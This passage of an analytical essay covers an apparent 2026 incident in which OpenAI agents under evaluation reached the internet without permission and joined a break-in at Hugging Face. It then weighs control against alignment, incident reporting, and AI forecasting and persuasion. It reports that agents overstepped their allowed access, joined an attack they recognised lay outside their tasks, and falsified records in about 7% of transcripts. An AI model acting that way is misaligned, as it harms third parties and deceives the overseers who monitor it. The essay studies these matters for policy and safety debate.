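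The incident is also a small test of whether institutions use the time they have. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, two weeks before the attack, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On July 5, the security team responded to a related failure, and evaluations later resumed. The leaders of that response did not know the significance of what the agents had been doing. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

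OpenAI had about six weeks, more knowledge of the technology than any regulator, and full authority to stop the test. It failed for ordinary reasons, mainly because what one group of employees knew did not reach another. This kind of friction inside organisations slows their adoption of new technology, which the normal-technology view relies on to give society time, but it also slows their response to danger.

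### Ordinary security as the remedy

Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay in their newsletter. They see the incident mainly as a security failure, and think that spending more on control (limits set from outside the AI system) would probably help more than spending more on alignment. In their view, OpenAI left out known control methods that would have prevented the attack, and existing corporate governance norms would also have prevented it.

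They want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also call for more research on control, usable tools based on known techniques, and governance standards that would make companies adopt them. They do not claim that controlling agents is simply old-fashioned computer security. They are "cautiously optimistic" that, with the right investments and policies, control methods can keep up with more capable agents, but they consider it an open question whether companies will change their behaviour.

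These remedies fit the distinction Narayanan and Kapoor drew in May between normal and extraordinary intervention. They call a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the usual democratic process. Liability for a break-in does none of these things. They cite the internet as a precedent. Worms and viruses at first gave attackers a huge advantage, and teenagers could bring down major shopping sites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and sending out fixes faster, and society did not restrict access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the transition was painful and that earlier government help might have reduced the harm.

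In the September essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that they paid too little attention to risks that arise during development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. The first two admissions concern the premises that harm comes with deployment and that institutions use the time that slow adoption gives them. They also affect policy, because the 2025 essay approved of regulators focusing on the use of AI rather than its development, with exceptions such as transparency. Standards for how companies test unreleased models are rules about development, so the remedy may be ordinary, but it has to apply earlier than the original view suggested.

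OpenAI disagrees that this was primarily a matter of security and, according to CyberScoop, concluded that alignment had failed just as much. The METR investigation gives this some support, because agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. Better barriers would have stopped these agents, so both diagnoses can be right about July, but they differ about the future. If agents get better at bypassing barriers faster than engineers improve the barriers, control alone will not be enough. The adoption histories of steam and electricity don't show which will improve faster.

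One of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, that danger will grow gradually and visibly, does have support. The agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still far from able to do serious harm. They were bad at hiding it, but they were already trying. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though always on a small scale. Early warnings are useful only while monitoring can still detect what agents try to hide.

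Early warnings also have to reach people outside the company. Everybody on the river knew when a steamboat exploded, but a company may be the only one that knows what its unreleased model did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to record incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. The EU's AI Act already requires some reporting, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the duty has important gaps and that similar incidents could go unreported if regulators read it narrowly.

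### Predictions about persuasion and forecasting

Part of the safety argument depends on what AI will be able to do, regardless of how fast it spreads. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly humans working in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interest. Both predictions follow from their view that skilled people already perform near the limit set by unavoidable error. The predictions matter for safety because Narayanan and Kapoor think AI would be much easier to control if it were not superhumanly persuasive.

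Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability they gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Suppose the best possible probability, given everything anyone could know at the time, is *p*, and the forecaster says *q*. The expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

If an event has a probability of 0.7, a perfect forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.21, and one who says 0.6 expects 0.22. The 0.21 is unavoidable error, and the extra 0.01 comes from misjudging the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that this second kind of error is already small for well-trained teams, so AI has little left to improve.

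In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, its ongoing comparison of AI systems and people at forecasting. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, scored 0.081 and the best language model scored 0.101, where lower is better. From the trend, the institute projected that models would catch up around late 2026. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 2025 gap is a poor guide to the present one. Catching up would be compatible with the prediction, which only rules out a meaningful lead for AI. ForecastBench also includes many questions about economic data and other statistics, whereas the prediction concerns geopolitics.

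*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* makes the forecasting prediction harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that human ability includes the tools people use, including AI, so better AI will often improve both sides of the comparison. If the human team can use the same AI, the AI alone can match or beat the team only if the people add nothing or make the forecasts worse. They accept that this has happened in chess, where people can hardly do better than defer to the AI. A fair test would therefore compare teams using AI with the AI alone on the same geopolitical questions. If the teams did no better, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong to think that forecasting differs from chess.

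The persuasion prediction is also hard to test. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an earlier study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which some people only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI, and others could donate a £20 bonus to charity. They think such tests may show little about whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous, because people often donate willingly.

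The objection is reasonable, since donating costs the donor something but is not clearly against their interest. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave open how much to allow for minor human limitations such as impatience, so an AI that outperformed people mainly by being more patient might not refute their prediction. Researchers can't ethically test the prediction by persuading people to ruin themselves, so the best evidence may come from comparing fraud by people with fraud by AI.

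Records of how past technologies spread, such as how long factories took to install motors, cannot settle whether a chatbot can talk someone out of their savings or forecast an election better than a team of experts. If AI could do the first, slow adoption would not contain the danger, because a single fraud ring using it would be enough to cause harm.
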